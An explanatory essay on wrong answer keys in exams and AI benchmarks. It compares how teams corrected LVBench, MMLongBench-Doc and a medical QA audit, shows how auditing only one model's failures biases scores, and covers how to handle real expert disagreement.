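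Statistics may not reveal such an error either. In *Pyramid Power* (1981), Wainer examined a question from the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, whose answer key was wrong. Even with the answers of almost 830,000 students, a detailed analysis would have given no hint of the mistake. This can happen when strong students make the same mistake as the question's writer, because the question then appears to separate strong students from weak ones as usual.

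Exam boards therefore depend on people who can see the questions and the keys. According to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, two errors came to light in 1981 because a New York law made test publishers give students their questions and the expected answers. Compass Prep reports that in 2019 one of its tutors and a student in San Francisco were going through a similar report of questions and answers when they found that the key to one question accepted only the whole numbers from 10 to 14, so an answer such as 12.5 was marked wrong. This time the College Board could keep the question. It changed the scores and notified the students whose scores would go up, according to Applerouth's *The College Board Reports Error in Scoring on Math Question* (2019).

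### Three benchmark corrections

Three teams corrected or audited AI benchmarks in 2026, and each used a different procedure.

LVBench has 1,549 multiple-choice questions about 103 long videos. *LVBench* (2024) promised high-quality answers through expert annotators and quality control. For *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar had 34 annotators from an outside company answer all the questions again.

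MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions about PDF documents that average 47.5 pages. Its original checks had three stages, including one in which annotators checked each other's work, according to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026). Zhang (2026) published a corrected version in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*.

The third is the audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large*, in which one AI model flagged doubtful answer keys and a second defended them.

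| | Piercy and colleagues | *From Small to Large* | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | All 1,549 | 612 of 3,076 | Mainly those that one AI system got wrong |
| Judge sees the key | After answering | Apparently from the start | From the start |
| Reason to reject a key | The annotator's own answer differs | Both AI reviewers reject it | A page or calculation proves it wrong |
| Outcome | 313 correct answers changed, 19 questions excluded | 125 of 136 flags stood | 106 questions changed or removed |

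### Answer first, then look at the key

Like GPQA's specialists, the LVBench annotators answered before they saw the answer key. They wrote an answer in their own words, cited the part of the video that supported it, and only then chose the matching option, if there was one. Anyone who doubts an answer can watch the cited part.

Piercy and colleagues say they corrected 20.5% of the keys (313 of the 1,530 questions that remained). The correct answer moved to a different original option in only 94 cases. In the other 219, it moved to an option that the company had reworded, and some of the old wordings may have been good enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% with the old keys, so it must have matched at least 70 of the 313 answers that later changed. It scored 84.9% with the new keys. Gaia, a proprietary agent whose design Piercy and colleagues keep private, rose from 82.2% to 86.3%. It is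 unclear why Gaia gained so much more, and Piercy and colleagues do not treat the relabelling as evidence about which system is better.

In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), the adjudicator who settles a dispute first records a judgement without seeing the two raters' labels. The adjudicator then sees the labels in random order, without the raters' names, and records a final decision with the evidence and a reason. Comparing the two judgements would show how often seeing the labels changes the adjudicator's judgement.

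The medical auditor also had to choose an answer before judging the key, but it could apparently see the key while choosing. The second reviewer overturned only 11 of its 136 flags, so either nearly all the flags were good or the two AI reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. No clinician has checked the flags. Most of the 125 that stood were about what the question allowed rather than a plain medical error: 63 were for ambiguous or otherwise flawed questions, 37 for an equally defensible alternative, 22 for a wrong key and 3 for an outdated one.

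### Who defends the key, and who has to prove what

None of these three procedures gives the question's writer a chance to answer the objection. By contrast, eBird's reviewers ask the observer before they reject a sighting, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam consulted the question's writer. Only the writer can say for certain which reading of an ambiguous question they intended. When the writer is unavailable, a reviewer told to defend the answer key is a reasonable substitute, but has to guess what the writer meant.

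Another option is to keep a record of each item so that someone else can settle disputes about it. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems, a senior expert reads the full history of a disputed item. The expert then makes a final decision to keep the original version, accept the reviewer's revision, or rewrite the item and give reasons.

Zhang put the burden of proof on whoever challenges the answer key. One key gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods from 2016 to 2017 as 60.3%, but the allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the change was −60.3%. Of the 106 corrections, 93 come with a reason like this, so users can check the argument.

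On about 95 other questions, a capable AI system's answer differed from the key, but Zhang left the key unchanged because he could not prove it wrong. If all of those keys were wrong, they would make up almost 9% of the keys in the corrected benchmark. HLE-Verified, by contrast, passed a question only if there was good evidence that it was sound. Zhang's strict rule makes sense because he works for PageIndex, a company with its own document-reading product, and looser corrections could easily have favoured systems like it.

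Another correction of the same benchmark changed far more questions. Veselka (2026), in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, used an AI pipeline to check the questions and answers against the documents. The pipeline flagged 342 questions, and after reviewing them by hand, Veselka modified 251, removed 16 and left 75 unchanged. Veselka's looser standard, which also covered grammar and misleading wording, explains only part of the difference from Zhang's 106. The pipeline also searched beyond the questions that one system had failed.

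When neither side can prove its case, an organiser can report the score with and without the disputed questions, so readers can see how much they affect it.

### Correct the key, accept more answers or remove the question

Zhang's corrections show how the repair depends on the fault:

| Fault | Questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded answer is wrong | 26 | Correct the answer |
| The question has a typo, a wrong page or a false premise | 19 | Reword the question |
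| Two readings are defensible | 19 | State the intended reading |
| The answer is incomplete | 16 | Add what is missing |
| The key says "Not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 | Give the answer |
| The file is the wrong document | 10 | Remove the question |
| The key gives an answer that the document doesn't support | 2 | Change the key to "Not answerable" |

Rewording a question can create a new ambiguity. One question asked for a company's "total debt", but the filing listed several kinds of borrowing, as well as leases. The first revision asked for "all debt plus all lease liabilities". That settled whether to count leases, but "all debt" could also include $41 million of short-term borrowing that appeared only in a note. The final version lists the balance sheet lines to add up.

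Accepting more answers also carries a risk. The original benchmark's answer key was inconsistent on questions about things a document doesn't contain. Of the questions beginning "how many", 14 had the key 0 and 56 had the key "Not answerable", even though some questions in the two groups had essentially the same form. Zhang accepts "none" as well as "Not answerable" only if the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it. A question about bicycles in a street photograph that shows three cars, a truck and no bicycle meets both conditions. A question about "Figure 10" in a paper that has no Figure 10 does not, because "none" would imply that someone had looked at the figure.

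Zhang reviewed all 208 questions with the key "Not answerable" and widened the key for 14 of them. Another candidate for widening passed two rounds of human review. The question asked for another two companies with phone numbers in a set of slides, and the answer appeared to be "none", but a program then found one such company. Zhang recommends running a check like this before widening any key, since a key that accepts a wrong answer will keep accepting it without anyone noticing.

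Organisers can also keep a doubtful item and flag it. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark about AI tutors, two stages of labelling conflicted on 57 of 1,500 items. A senior researcher removed 21 that didn't test the intended risk. The other 36 were valid but fitted more than one category, and they stayed in with a flag.

### Why checking only the failures inflates scores

Zhang found most of the errors by looking at questions that one AI system had answered confidently but got no credit for. This is an efficient way to find wrong answer keys that lower the system's score, but it misses those that raise it.

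Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 40 of the answer keys are wrong. On those 40 questions, each model gives the right answer 30 times and gets no credit, and makes the same mistake as the key 10 times and gets credit. Auditors then check only the questions A was marked wrong on and correct the 30 wrong keys among them. On those 30 questions, B had given the right answer 23 times and the key's wrong answer 7 times.

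| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the old keys | 780 | 780 |
| Score after correcting only the keys that A failed | 810 | 796 |
| Score after correcting every wrong key | 800 | 800 |

A now appears to be 1.4 percentage points better than B, even though every correction was right. The corrections also raised A's score above its true level.

Removing questions has a similar effect. The medical auditor flagged 125 questions, including 65 that all twelve models had missed. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 86.8% to 89.9% when the researchers removed all 125. Removing only those 65 would have raised it to 88.7%, even if their answer keys had all been correct.

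The auditor flagged none of the 60 control questions, which every model had answered correctly, but up to about 5% of the 1,448 such questions, or some 70, could still be faulty. The auditor did not check another 1,076 questions that some models had missed but on which the four leading models agreed.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a similar safeguard in a comparison of two AI judges. People who could not see the benchmark's labels reviewed every item that at least one judge got wrong, plus a sample of those that both got right. The researchers fixed the procedure before the review began. For OMIBench, senior reviewers instead rechecked a random 5% of the items each week, without knowing who had written them.

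Such a sample measures the bias but does not remove it. In the example above, 200 random questions from the 780 that A "passed" would contain only two or three of the ten wrong keys. Correcting all ten would require checking every question, as the LVBench annotators did.

### When experts really differ

Annotators can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical answers, distinguishes between annotators who miss information, those who choose the wrong label, and those who simply disagree with the others. To tell these cases apart, the study has a medical expert judge the disputed passage and, in a separate review, has someone compare it with authoritative published sources.

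Some disagreements remain after everyone has seen the evidence. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study found that the standard definitions did not clearly class some photographs with many small haemorrhages as either "moderate" or "severe". They agreed on a more precise boundary, but another panel could reasonably have drawn it elsewhere. In PubMedQA, one of the benchmarks in the medical audit, models judge whether a study's abstract supports a claim by answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". Deciding how much qualification turns a "yes" into a "maybe" is partly a matter of judgement. One question is whether a count of egg follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than a woman's age and a hormone level do. The benchmark's answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes".

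For disputed questions, the spread of expert answers is more informative than a single answer key. CIFAR-10H, which *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses as a reference, has about 50 human votes for each of the small photographs in CIFAR-10's test set. The most common vote differs from the official label on only 0.8% of the images, but the votes also show which images people disagree on.

Suppose six of ten doctors answer "yes" to a question and four answer "maybe". If the answer key accepts only "yes", a model that answers "maybe" gets no credit, although 40% of the doctors agree with it. To reward a model for predicting how doctors are divided, an organiser could instead ask it how likely a doctor is to give each answer, then add up the squared differences between its probabilities and the actual shares. A model that gives 60% to "yes" and 40% to "maybe" has an error of zero, while one that gives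 100% to "yes" has an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.

Ten votes give only a rough estimate. If six out of ten doctors say "yes", the share of all doctors who would say "yes" could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Fifty expert votes per question would be too expensive for most benchmarks, so it makes sense to collect more votes only where the first few experts still disagree after discussing the evidence.

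The discussion has to come first, because a split vote can also mean that one person has noticed something the others missed. In a vote on the rolling circle problem, nearly everyone would have chosen 3, and the few students who could prove that the answer was 4 would have seemed only to have a different opinion.
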